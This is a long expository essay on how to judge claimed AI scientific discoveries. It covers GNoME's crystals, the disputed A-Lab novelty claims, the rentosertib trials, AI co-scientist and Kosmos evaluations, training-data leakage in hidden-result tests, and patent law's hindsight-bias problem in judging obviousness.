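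Heat favors the random mixture. Mixing two elements randomly in equal amounts over the same positions lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 for each mixed atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 0.076 electronvolts. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are mixed, so the reduction averages about 0.030 electronvolts per atom over the whole crystal. The ordered version would be stable in the furnace only if its energy were lower than the random mixture's by more than that, which is unlikely for two elements so alike.

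The same problem appears in the full list. Sorting similar elements into separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about 34% of it, all lack a center of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it covers about 1% of structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", although they expected the list to contain some and considered the underlying method sound. Their random sample was small. If a quarter of the list, or about 96,000 compounds, were strikingly novel, ten random entries would include none of them about 6% of the time. The sample is strong evidence that most of the list isn't strikingly novel, but tens of thousands of entries still could be. Hindsight may also have made the known relatives look more obvious, because the chemists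 searched for them after seeing each prediction. This effect was probably small, since chemists knew long before GNoME that rare-earth metals can replace one another.

DeepMind told 404 Media (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*) that it stood by all its claims and had deliberately put new elements into known structures. This is a reasonable answer on novelty, since a familiar structure with different elements can have valuable properties. Cheetham and Seshadri agree that most breakthroughs in materials come from exploring compounds already on record, so a longer list could help. But they would call a compound a material only once it does something useful, and nobody had shown that for any of the 384,870. Merchant and colleagues had picked out 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries. The critics replied that the examples contained elements such as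 tellurium and iodine, whose ions let lithium through easily but usually break down at a battery's voltages.

### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

The original report, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), now has a milder title, with "inorganic" in place of "novel". The team started from compounds that a public database, the Materials Project, had marked as theoretical and as stable or nearly so. They removed those with rare, toxic or radioactive elements and those whose formulas appeared in two reference works, which left 432. Of these, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the team chose the ones with ingredients that were easy to get.

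Machine-learning models trained on 33,343 published recipes then suggested up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the sample was the target, another program proposed a new recipe that avoided the reactions that had gone wrong. About 30% of the 353 recipes the laboratory tried produced their target.

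A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, software calculates the pattern that a proposed crystal would produce and adjusts the model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. This is called Rietveld refinement. A good match shows that the proposed crystal could be in the sample, but it doesn't rule out a known crystal, or a mixture of several, with nearly the same pattern.

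Chemists at Princeton and University College London checked for such alternatives. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 36 compounds that the Berkeley team had classed as clear successes, and found problems with 35 of them. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the data very badly. In 24 there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version existed. In 8 the team had refined the data against a different structure from the one it had predicted, and 3 compounds were already in the literature. (Some had more than one of these problems.)

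One of the 36 was Mg₃NiO₄, which was supposed to have magnesium and nickel atoms in separate positions. That arrangement would produce an extra X-ray peak near 21°, which the sample didn't have. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the repeating unit of the crystal shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as expected if nickel made up a quarter of the metal atoms. The sample was a mixture that chemists had studied for years, and it formed only after the researchers had reground the robot's product by hand and heated it to a higher temperature. Five other compounds belonged to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

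Leeman and colleagues had to read the X-ray data off published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are definitive. But their point about the missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄ doesn't depend on precise data.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, had answered early criticism in December 2023 on LinkedIn. According to Chemistry World (2024), he conceded that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. This evidence does not settle whether the compounds were new, because the Mg₃NiO₄ sample also had the right ingredients.

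In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, an instance of leakage.

| Source | Compounds made | New to science |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 41 of 58 | 41 |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 3 of 58 | 0 |
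| Corrected paper, 2026 | 36 of 57, with 4 more uncertain | No number claimed |

The 36 in the correction are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Most of the gap between 3 and 36 comes from different definitions of success. The corrected paper counts either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so a disordered mixture that chemists already knew can count as a success. That is a defensible test of whether a robot can follow a plan, but it doesn't show that the robot discovered anything. A one-sentence summary attached to the corrected article still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

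Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystal structures to meet specified requirements, had a similar problem. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reports that MatterGen's showcase "novel" compound, which contains tantalum and chromium, was in its training data.

### Why a large count is easy to produce

Fifteen metals, the rare earths and yttrium, have very similar chemistry. If a known crystal has three distinct positions that these metals could fill, there are 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ways to fill them with three different metals. A DFT calculation that ignores disorder may classify many of these as separate stable compounds, so the count of new materials can grow by thousands without a new chemical idea.

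At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, trying to make all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals would take about 310 years, and would show only which ones the laboratory could make. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, one of the A-Lab's critics, told 404 Media that chemists already have about 50,000 unique inorganic crystals and know the properties of only a fraction of them. She said it might be more useful to predict what materials can do.

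Smaller projects have produced numbers that are easier to interpret. Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* describes a 2024 project at the Toyota Research Institute that used AI to screen compounds of oxygen and two other elements. The electricity cost about $2.50 for each compound identified. The researchers chose six finalists, tried to make them, and reported one new crystal, of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. A year later, a group led from Singapore found two more in the same class. These counts are far smaller than 2.2 million, but researchers had made and checked each crystal.

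### A drug tested on patients

Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach seems to suit molecules better than inorganic solids. Changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure and properties in an obvious way, while a solid can absorb substitute atoms and look the same. So for a drug molecule, the harder question is usually whether it works in patients, and medicine has an established test for that.

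Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that promotes scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from the target to a molecule ready for formal development in roughly 18 months. It then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

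*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results in patients. In the trial, 71 patients in China were randomly assigned to take 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks, while staying on their usual medicines. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The main aim was to test safety, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

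The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which normally declines in this disease. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Serious side effects were uncommon and about equally frequent in all groups. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

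The difference of 119 mL is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. Suppose that changes over 12 weeks vary from one patient to another with a standard deviation of 180 mL, which is an assumption but a plausible one. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 18 is then

180 × √(2/18) = 60 mL

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 240 mL. The drug could be doing almost nothing or a great deal. With three doses, chance also had three opportunities to make one of them look good, although a benefit at the highest single dose is what one would expect from a drug that works.

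A trial usually aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which takes about 16 × (standard deviation / effect)² patients in each group. For an effect of 119 mL, that is about 36 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had. If the true effect is 60 mL, it is about 140. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* notes that Xu and colleagues asked for longer trials with larger and more varied groups of patients. The drug's significance also depends on how it compares with existing treatments, because American doctors could already prescribe two approved drugs, pirfenidone and nintedanib, when the results came out.

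Insilico Medicine announced the larger phase III trial of rentosertib in July 2026 in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Phase III is the stage that normally decides whether regulators approve a drug. The first patient received a dose by 9 September, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), which calls the trial the world's first phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. Until the trial produces results, rentosertib is only a promising candidate.

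Even a clear success in a placebo-controlled trial would not show how much credit AI deserves. The trial measures the drug's effect, not whether the company's biologists would have picked TNIK anyway or whether AI finds better drugs than older methods do. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the company's average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate as 13 months, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. That is evidence about speed, and it comes from the company that sells the method. Showing that AI also chooses better drugs would require comparing clinical trial success rates for many AI-designed drugs and many designed without AI.

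### Proteins that bind

Some laboratory tests are much quicker than a clinical trial. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialized biology models. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

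This percentage is easier to interpret than GNoME's 80%, because it came from testing whether each protein bound its target, while GNoME's came from checking one calculation against another. Even a rate this low is useful, because if each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance that at least one binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). The chance will be lower for harder targets.

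Judging the model's ability from the 11% requires a comparison with specialized programs on the same targets. Those programs also supplied sequences and chose among candidates here, so GPT-6.2 doesn't deserve all the credit. Binding is also only an early step in developing a drug. Rentosertib had to block its target before anyone gave it to a volunteer, and it still isn't known to be effective.

### The price of an outside check

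Re-analysing published data is the check that takes the least work. Leeman and colleagues did it in about two months without any new experiments. They could do this because the A-Lab's team had published its X-ray patterns. The formal correction took 26 months, so anyone who relied on the official record would have believed that there were 41 new compounds for more than two years after specialists had given good reasons to doubt it.

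Making the material again takes more work, and a failure is hard to interpret. Roughly 70% of the A-Lab's recipes did not produce their targets, including many recipes for targets it eventually made. By the team's count, Mg₃NiO₄ and one other target formed only after people did that extra regrinding and heating. So if an outside laboratory can't make one of GNoME's crystals, either the prediction or the recipe may be wrong. A success is much more informative, provided the laboratory also measures the composition and rules out known compounds. Leeman and colleagues recommend growing a small single crystal where possible, because X-rays reveal the structure less ambiguously in a single crystal than in a powder.

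Establishing novelty takes a literature search by someone who knows that the ordered and disordered versions of a crystal may appear under different formulas. Neither repeating the work nor using the product can establish it. Painters, for example, used Naples yellow for centuries before the A-Lab made related compounds. Practical use is good evidence of significance, and it is hard to fake when patients, doctors or battery makers have to choose the product over alternatives. But this evidence is slow to appear. Rentosertib has taken more than a year to get from its first published results in patients to the start of the decisive trial, and nobody has yet reported a widely used product made from any of GNoME's 381,000 crystals.

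## AI systems that reproduce unpublished results

Outside laboratories are slow to check an AI system's idea because they have to make the crystal or run the trial first. A laboratory that has finished an experiment but not yet published it can check much faster, by asking the system the same question and comparing the answers. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, did this with the AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses. In February 2025 he and Google reported that the system had reached his group's conclusion.

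### A question about borrowed tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to certain bacteria and so determines which ones the phage can enter. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that spread by exploiting phages and can include genes for antibiotic resistance. Penadés's group had spent years studying one family of these elements, called cf-PICIs, which make their own capsids but no tails. The group wanted to know how cf-PICIs had reached so many bacterial species.

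The answer was that a bursting cell releases cf-PICI capsids without tails. Outside the cell, the capsids attach to loose tails left by various phages, and the tail determines which bacteria each capsid can enter. Penadés explained in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, that the group had long assumed burst cells released only complete, infective particles.

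Penadés's colleague Tiago Costa had already tried the co-scientist on a different problem, how bacteria start passing DNA directly to one another (conjugation). The system offered five hypotheses, and Costa realised that checking even the best one would take months, so Penadés suggested asking it something they had already answered. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for the design, that an AI's hypothesis can take decades to validate.

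The co-scientist runs several programs on Google's Gemini model. Some write hypotheses and others criticise them. A ranking program compares the hypotheses in debates and gives each an Elo rating, like a chess player's, before the system revises the best ones. The researchers gave it the question, a little background and a paper the group had published in 2023, but none of their unpublished data. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so widen their own range of hosts, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026).

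They write that this "precisely matched" the main finding. Penadés gives a more qualified account in the interview. He says the system got the final picture right and pointed to two proteins, the adapter and the connector. The group knew that these proteins control which tails a capsid can use. But the system did not explain how the capsids come to have those tails, and its output lacked many of the new concepts in the group's paper. The output therefore matched the main finding as summarized in one sentence, but only part of the mechanism.

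### The 2023 paper

New Scientist soon pointed out that the 2023 paper had already reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At the time, the group thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, so the co-scientist still had to infer that they could use tails from many phages. The question helped with that step too, because it asked how cf-PICIs reach many species, and biologists already knew that tails determine the host.

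Penadés replied that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. This is a reasonable defence, since most hypotheses combine published facts. His own group knew those facts better than anyone and had gone years without combining them. The step also looks smaller now that the answer is known, and this hindsight effect is a long-standing problem in patent law.

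But a mistaken assumption had held the group back, and the co-scientist may have overlooked it. Considering the assumption and rejecting it would have shown better judgement, but the hypothesis would have been the same either way. Repeating the run without the 2023 paper would at least show how much that paper contributed.

Comparing two days with a decade of work is also misleading. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés as saying that the system proposed the same hypothesis his team had reached through years of painstaking work. The team spent much of that time finding the facts that the co-scientist read, and then showing by experiment that the hypothesis was true. *Cell* published the experiments and the AI comparison as separate papers in 2025, according to Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers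 new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

A single match between an AI system's answer and an unpublished result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried. If 20 laboratories each ask the system a question, the one that sees a match is the most likely to publicize it.

Google's researchers also tried the co-scientist on questions without a known answer. It suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and cancer specialists picked five from its top 30. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory, although one of those three had already shown limited benefit on its own in relapsed patients. Of three further drugs without earlier evidence against this leukaemia, one worked well, but it acts on a protein that other researchers had already studied in the disease. When specialists ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 problems, the co-scientist's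 average rank of 2.36 was the best, but only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, works from data as well as literature. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and the system runs many analyses and literature searches in parallel for up to 12 hours, recording what it learns in a shared store. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites a paper or the code behind it, so the reports are much easier to check than most scientific prose.

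In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. They judged 79.4% to be supported overall. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for claims about the literature and 57.9% for synthesis statements, which interpret the two together.

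These percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for synthesis could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The synthesis rate still matters most here, because a claimed discovery is nearly always a synthesis. If a claimed discovery depends on two analyses, one claim from the literature and one interpretation, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are correct is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 35%.

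Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries, and three of them repeat work that people had already done:

- In mice whose brains had been cooled, the main chemical change was in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which the cells seemed to be recycling. The group that collected the data had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it.
- In the manufacture of perovskite solar cells, humidity during heating mattered more than any other single condition. A preprint had reported this.
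- In the brains of five species, the number of connections per neuron followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of highly connected neurons. This was also in a preprint.

Two others add support to existing findings, one on a protein that may protect against scarring of the heart and one on a genetic variant that protects against type 2 diabetes. The remaining two are a new method of analysis and a proposed mechanism for the ageing of neurons. The abstract describes all four as novel contributions, which is generous for the two that support existing findings.

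In the mouse study, Kosmos's estimates of how much the 15 leading substances changed agreed almost perfectly with the original group's (R² = 0.998). Both had analysed the same measurements, so the agreement shows little more than that the arithmetic was right. Kosmos's choice of nucleotide recycling as the explanation, out of everything in the data, is more informative. In the solar cell run, Kosmos reported that the current fell steadily as the amount of solvent vapour rose, a relationship missing from the preprint that the researchers then confirmed.

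### Hiding a discovery on purpose

Penadés happened to have an unpublished answer, but researchers can also create this situation deliberately by hiding a known discovery from a system and asking it to find it again. In 2024 the computer scientist Xiaoxin Yin proposed a set of "Turing tests" for an AI scientist along these lines. In one, the system must work out from records of the sky that the planets circle the sun, without access to human knowledge that might reveal the answer. Demis Hassabis has suggested training a model only on texts written up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

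Both proposals are attractive because nobody disputes the importance of the target. Hassabis's is difficult in practice. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak. Before a success could count, someone would have to search the training data very carefully for later material, such as a modern editor's introduction in a scan of an old book. The testers would also know which puzzle to pose, whereas Einstein had to decide to work on gravity.

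In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran a smaller test of this kind on recent AI research. They chose three papers that had earned talks at the ICLR conference and, before any run, split each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts. Their system, Station, puts six AI agents in a simulated research community where they choose their own projects, run experiments and publish to one another. The agents received each paper's research question and the materials to study it, but had no web access. A language model read their final reports and counted a part as recovered if a report stated something substantively similar and gave evidence for it. Experts who didn't know which system had produced a report largely agreed with the model's scoring.

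| Subject of the hidden paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 (OpenAI) | AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing program plans ahead | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden structure in language models' outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How small neural networks remember | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The agents did best at early, descriptive findings and worst at those that needed several steps. For example, they could detect that the game-playing program represented its future moves, but missed that it planned both forwards and backwards. When Du and Chung removed two features that push agents to keep working on a project, the first score fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

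A score of this kind does not count anything outside the hidden paper. Du and Chung asked an author of the first oracle paper to rate 24 agent-written project proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author rated three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they pursued minor details. These ratings are useful evidence about the agents' taste, though researchers may well prefer the questions they chose to study themselves.

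### Scoring the evidence

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) argues that a test with a hidden target measures whether an AI system can recover that target, and cannot give credit for a sound claim that the original researchers never made. Such tests are also expensive because experts have to write an answer key for every paper.

The benchmark's 40 tasks come from studies published between 2018 and 2024. The agent receives a neutral goal and the raw data, and may claim whatever it thinks the data show, including that there is no effect. A language model then scores the claim on 29 items, including whether a reader can trace the evidence, whether the agent ran controls, and whether the result survives changes in the analysis. Four coding agents, all using the same model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned about 35 of the 45 points for traceable evidence, but only about 2 of the 15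 for controls and almost none of the 10 for confirming a result in other data.

Scoring the evidence is probably closer to what a careful referee does than checking for a match with a hidden paper, which can reward a lucky guess with thin support. But the score can reward a trivial result that is well documented, because none of its six qualities is importance. A hidden-paper test does include importance indirectly, because people have already judged the result worth finding. In Station's case the ICLR committee made that judgment, but two NeurIPS committees barely agreed on which papers deserved similar prominence.

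### How the answer gets in

The most obvious way for results to leak is through the training data. Station's agents could not use the web, but the first oracle paper appeared in 2025 and one of the underlying models, GPT-5.5, came out in April 2026, so the models may have been trained on the paper. Station did better on that paper than on the two from 2026, as we would expect if it had leaked, though three papers are too few to establish a pattern. Memory alone can't explain Station's score, because Codex Multiagent-v2 also ran on GPT models and recovered only 6.1%, as the table shows.

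A system can also look the answer up during the test. Mitchener and colleagues checked for this and found that Kosmos had not opened the brain-wiring preprint, which had been online since February 2025. The models might still have seen the preprint in training, so the team repeated the run with models whose training data ended before it appeared, and got the same two main results. Few groups run this control, which is a good one as long as the stated training cutoff is accurate.

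The materials and the wording of the question can also leak information about the result, and a cutoff date doesn't prevent this. The co-scientist had the 2023 paper. Chung, who helped prepare the planning task, co-authored its oracle paper and so knew what the agents ought to find. Giving agents a trained game-playing program and asking whether it forms plans already hints that there is something to find. *TruthInsightBench* withholds the original conclusions and sets each task's literature cutoff before its source study appeared, but acknowledges that a model may have seen related papers in training.

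*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) lists leakage among the things that can create apparent progress without new knowledge. The safest protection against leakage is to ask a question whose answer does not exist yet. Du and Chung gave Station two open questions, and on both the agents reported findings that resembled papers released after the models' cutoffs. One question concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for cats, from another model's number sequences. The agents and the later paper both found that the effect was strongest when the add-on used to train the model was medium-sized.

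This resembles the 736 crystals that chemists made while GNoME was predicting them. It is weaker in one respect, because Du and Chung looked for matching papers after seeing what the agents had found, and a long list of findings will match something. Agreement also doesn't make a finding correct. In July 2026 Lawrence Feng argued in an online post that subliminal learning happens at every model size, given enough data and the right training settings. If he is right, the agents and the human researchers may have made the same mistake.

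### Credit for a match

Reproducing an unpublished result is evidence of a system's ability. If a system can recover what took specialists years, a laboratory has some reason to spend money testing its next suggestion. The strength of that reason depends on whether the next question resembles the ones in the test, and these tests tend to use questions that people have already answered. A person also chose those questions, and Yang and colleagues make the same point about most current systems, which search within a problem that someone else has set up.

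But reproducing an unpublished result can't be a new discovery. Penadés's group had already found the result, which by Duede and Friedman's definition left no gap in knowledge for the co-scientist to bridge. This is true even though the group hadn't published it, just as an AI system doesn't make a new discovery by finding a forgotten solution in an old journal. The cf-PICI result's importance also comes from the experiments, which would matter just as much if nobody had used the co-scientist.

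In that run, the co-scientist suggested that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation, the direct transfer between bacteria that Costa studies. The group had not already established this. Penadés called the idea interesting and said his laboratory had begun to test it.

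## Patent law's test for an obvious invention

Penadés and his critics disagreed about how large a step the co-scientist had taken beyond published facts. Patent offices and courts answer similar questions for hundreds of thousands of applications a year, almost always after the inventor has explained the solution. The United States has been refining its test since 1790, and researchers have run experiments on how well people apply it.

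### A test of importance that lasted three years

The first US patent law let a board of three cabinet members, including Thomas Jefferson, grant a patent if they found the invention "sufficiently useful and important". The Supreme Court recounted in *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966) that Jefferson found it hard to draw a line between inventions that justified a monopoly and those that didn't, and that the board members couldn't spare the time from their other duties. Congress dropped the word "important" in 1793. No court ever ruled on what the word had meant, according to Gregory Mandel, a law professor at Temple University.

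The US patent statute once required only that an invention be new and useful. In 1851 the Supreme Court struck down a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because the change took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic had. For the next century judges asked whether an inventor had shown "invention", a word they never managed to define. Congress replaced that test in 1952 with the present rule, under which an inventor can't have a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given the prior art (what was already known). Courts must judge obviousness as of a single date, now the date of the application, but they often do so years later. Karshtedt (2021) discusses the resulting danger of hindsight in *Nonobviousness*.

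Under the 1952 law, the way an inventor reached a result also doesn't count against it. An invention can be patented whether it came from a lucky accident or years of trial and error. By the same logic, it shouldn't matter that a computer found a bin-packing rule by trying about a million candidates.

The obviousness test measures how far an invention goes beyond earlier work, so a product of little importance can pass. In 1997, for example, an appeals court overturned a ruling that mixing salt into a plastic fishing lure was obvious.

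### What counts as obvious

In *Graham*, the Supreme Court set out how to apply the rule. A judge establishes what the prior art was, how the invention differs from it and what level of skill was ordinary in the field, and then decides whether the invention was obvious. Mandel points out in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious".

The Court also allowed indirect evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and failed attempts by others. Commercial success is the most common kind but one of the least reliable, because good marketing can also produce it. Mandel found it in 33% of the cases reported over 18 months, and evidence of failed attempts in 12%. Long-felt need and failed attempts are more informative if skilled people knew about the problem and had the time and money to work on it. An invention is also less likely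 to be obvious if the prior art pointed away from it. In another 1966 case the Court upheld a patent on a battery whose parts were all well known, because anyone following the science of the time would have had reason not to combine them.

These kinds of evidence apply well to AI discoveries. Protein structure prediction had been a long-felt need since the 1970s, with a long record of failed attempts in the CASP contests. Penadés's group took years to reach its answer, which is good evidence that the step was not obvious, though it comes from only one group. The gluon formula has much less support of this kind, since hardly anyone had been looking for it and it may have gone unfound for that reason.

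In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc* (2007), the Supreme Court considered when a combination of known things is obvious. Teleflex controlled a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed part of it. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors both already existed, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, refused to treat the combination as obvious without a trial. It normally required proof of a "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" to combine the pieces, and it read the earlier patents as addressing different problems. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach as too rigid. It held that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious if the results are predictable, and that courts may take account of the inferences and creative steps an ordinary specialist would make. The person of ordinary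 skill, the Court wrote, is "not an automaton". The title of KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton* comes from this phrase.

The change affects how one would judge the co-scientist. Under the Federal Circuit's approach, a critic would have to find a written hint, perhaps in the group's 2023 paper. Under *KSR*, the critic could also argue that a competent microbiologist would have combined the existing findings without a hint, but would then have to explain why several competent microbiologists had not done so.

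Courts have varied widely in how often they find inventions obvious. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, looked at cases in which patent holders sued for infringement and lost. Obviousness was the reason for about 65% of these losses from the 1940s to 1982, fewer than 15% on average from 1984 to 2001, and fewer than 5% in 2005. After *KSR*, the share rose to nearly 20%. The mix of patents and lawsuits also changed over those decades, but the basic test in the statute had stayed the same since 1952. Mandel later found that courts had drifted back towards their habits from before *KSR*, and that decision-makers in similar positions disagreed strikingly often. The test therefore seems unreliable, much like peer review.

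### Judging with the answer in hand

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated hindsight bias experimentally in 1975. He gave people short accounts of events, such as a battle between British and Gurkha forces, and told some of them how the event had ended. He then asked them to estimate how likely each possible ending had been, as if they didn't know the real one. Their estimates leaned towards the ending they had heard, whether or not it was a likely one, and even when the researchers had made it up (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper).

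Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is much stronger, because it comes from more than a hundred other studies.

Mandel tested how hindsight affects judgments of whether an invention is obvious. He gave mock jurors the background to a real invention, including the prior art and the problem the inventor faced. Half of the scenarios also included a sentence revealing the solution. One invention was a baseball marked with finger positions to teach different pitches, and the other was the salted lure. Learning the solution raised the share who called the baseball obvious from 34% to 71%, and the lure from 23% to 54%. If the extra sentence only ever moved people towards "obvious",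 about half of the jurors who were told the solution and called the baseball obvious did so because they knew the answer.

Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) found that telling jurors about hindsight bias and instructing them to avoid it made no significant difference. Indirect evidence of the kind *Graham* allows didn't help either. Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* reported the same for the *Graham* steps and for the requirement of a suggestion to combine. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), people who judged an invention obvious in hindsight were more confident than those who judged it obvious in foresight. The same post reports that judges are as prone to the bias as jurors, and that patent examiners do only slightly better.

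Lunney and Johnson dispute what these experiments show. They point out that Mandel asked one group whether *a* solution would be obvious and the other whether *this* solution was, which are different questions. His jurors had about a page of information, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony about failed attempts and sleepless nights. "Bias" also means a departure from the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer here. In the real lawsuits over the baseball and the lure, two judges thought each invention obvious and two did not.

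They ran their own experiment with a toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss does:

| What respondents received | Share who called the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The problem and the prior art only | 48% |
| The same, plus the solution | 70% |
| The same, plus four possible solutions, without knowing which was real | 38% |
| The same four, after writing down their own idea first | 58% |

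Lunney and Johnson consider the last row the most realistic. Since 58% is statistically indistinguishable from 70%, they suggest that hindsight makes up for laypeople's lack of skill, which would otherwise make every problem look hard. Their objection about wording is good, but this conclusion goes too far. The last two groups had 50 people each, and if the others were about the same size, 58% is also statistically indistinguishable from 48%, the figure for people who knew nothing of the solution. The argument also applies less to AI discoveries, because their judges are usually specialists. A physicist, for example, can understand a question about gluons without being told the answer.

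Specialists, however, have trouble imagining what other people would find obvious. In one study that Mandel describes, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3%.

Hindsight can also make a result's importance seem obvious. The Parke–Taylor formula now looks like the natural start of a subfield, but for ten years hardly anybody built on it. AlphaFold's Nobel Prize now seems inevitable too. This may lead people to think they can recognise the next such result when it appears. The A-Lab's mistake also looked obvious once Leeman and colleagues had pointed out the missing X-ray peak, but Nature's referees had approved the paper.

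Patent lawyers also worry about errors in the other direction. *Foresight Bias in Patent Law* describes decision-makers who reject good inventions because they are too pessimistic about new technology. *Nonobviousness* (2008) mentions a "wow" factor, the tendency of juries to be awed by complicated technology. Both tendencies probably affect judgements of AI, with sceptics prone to the first and press releases encouraging the second.

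### Asking before the answer is known

Because people may be unable to ignore an answer once they know it, Mandel proposed splitting the decision in two. Jurors would first hear the problem and the prior art and judge how hard the problem was to solve, and only then learn what the inventor did. He recommended a similar split for patent office examiners. According to 271 Patent Blog, splitting produced far more accurate decisions than current methods, though the blog does not present the method as perfect.

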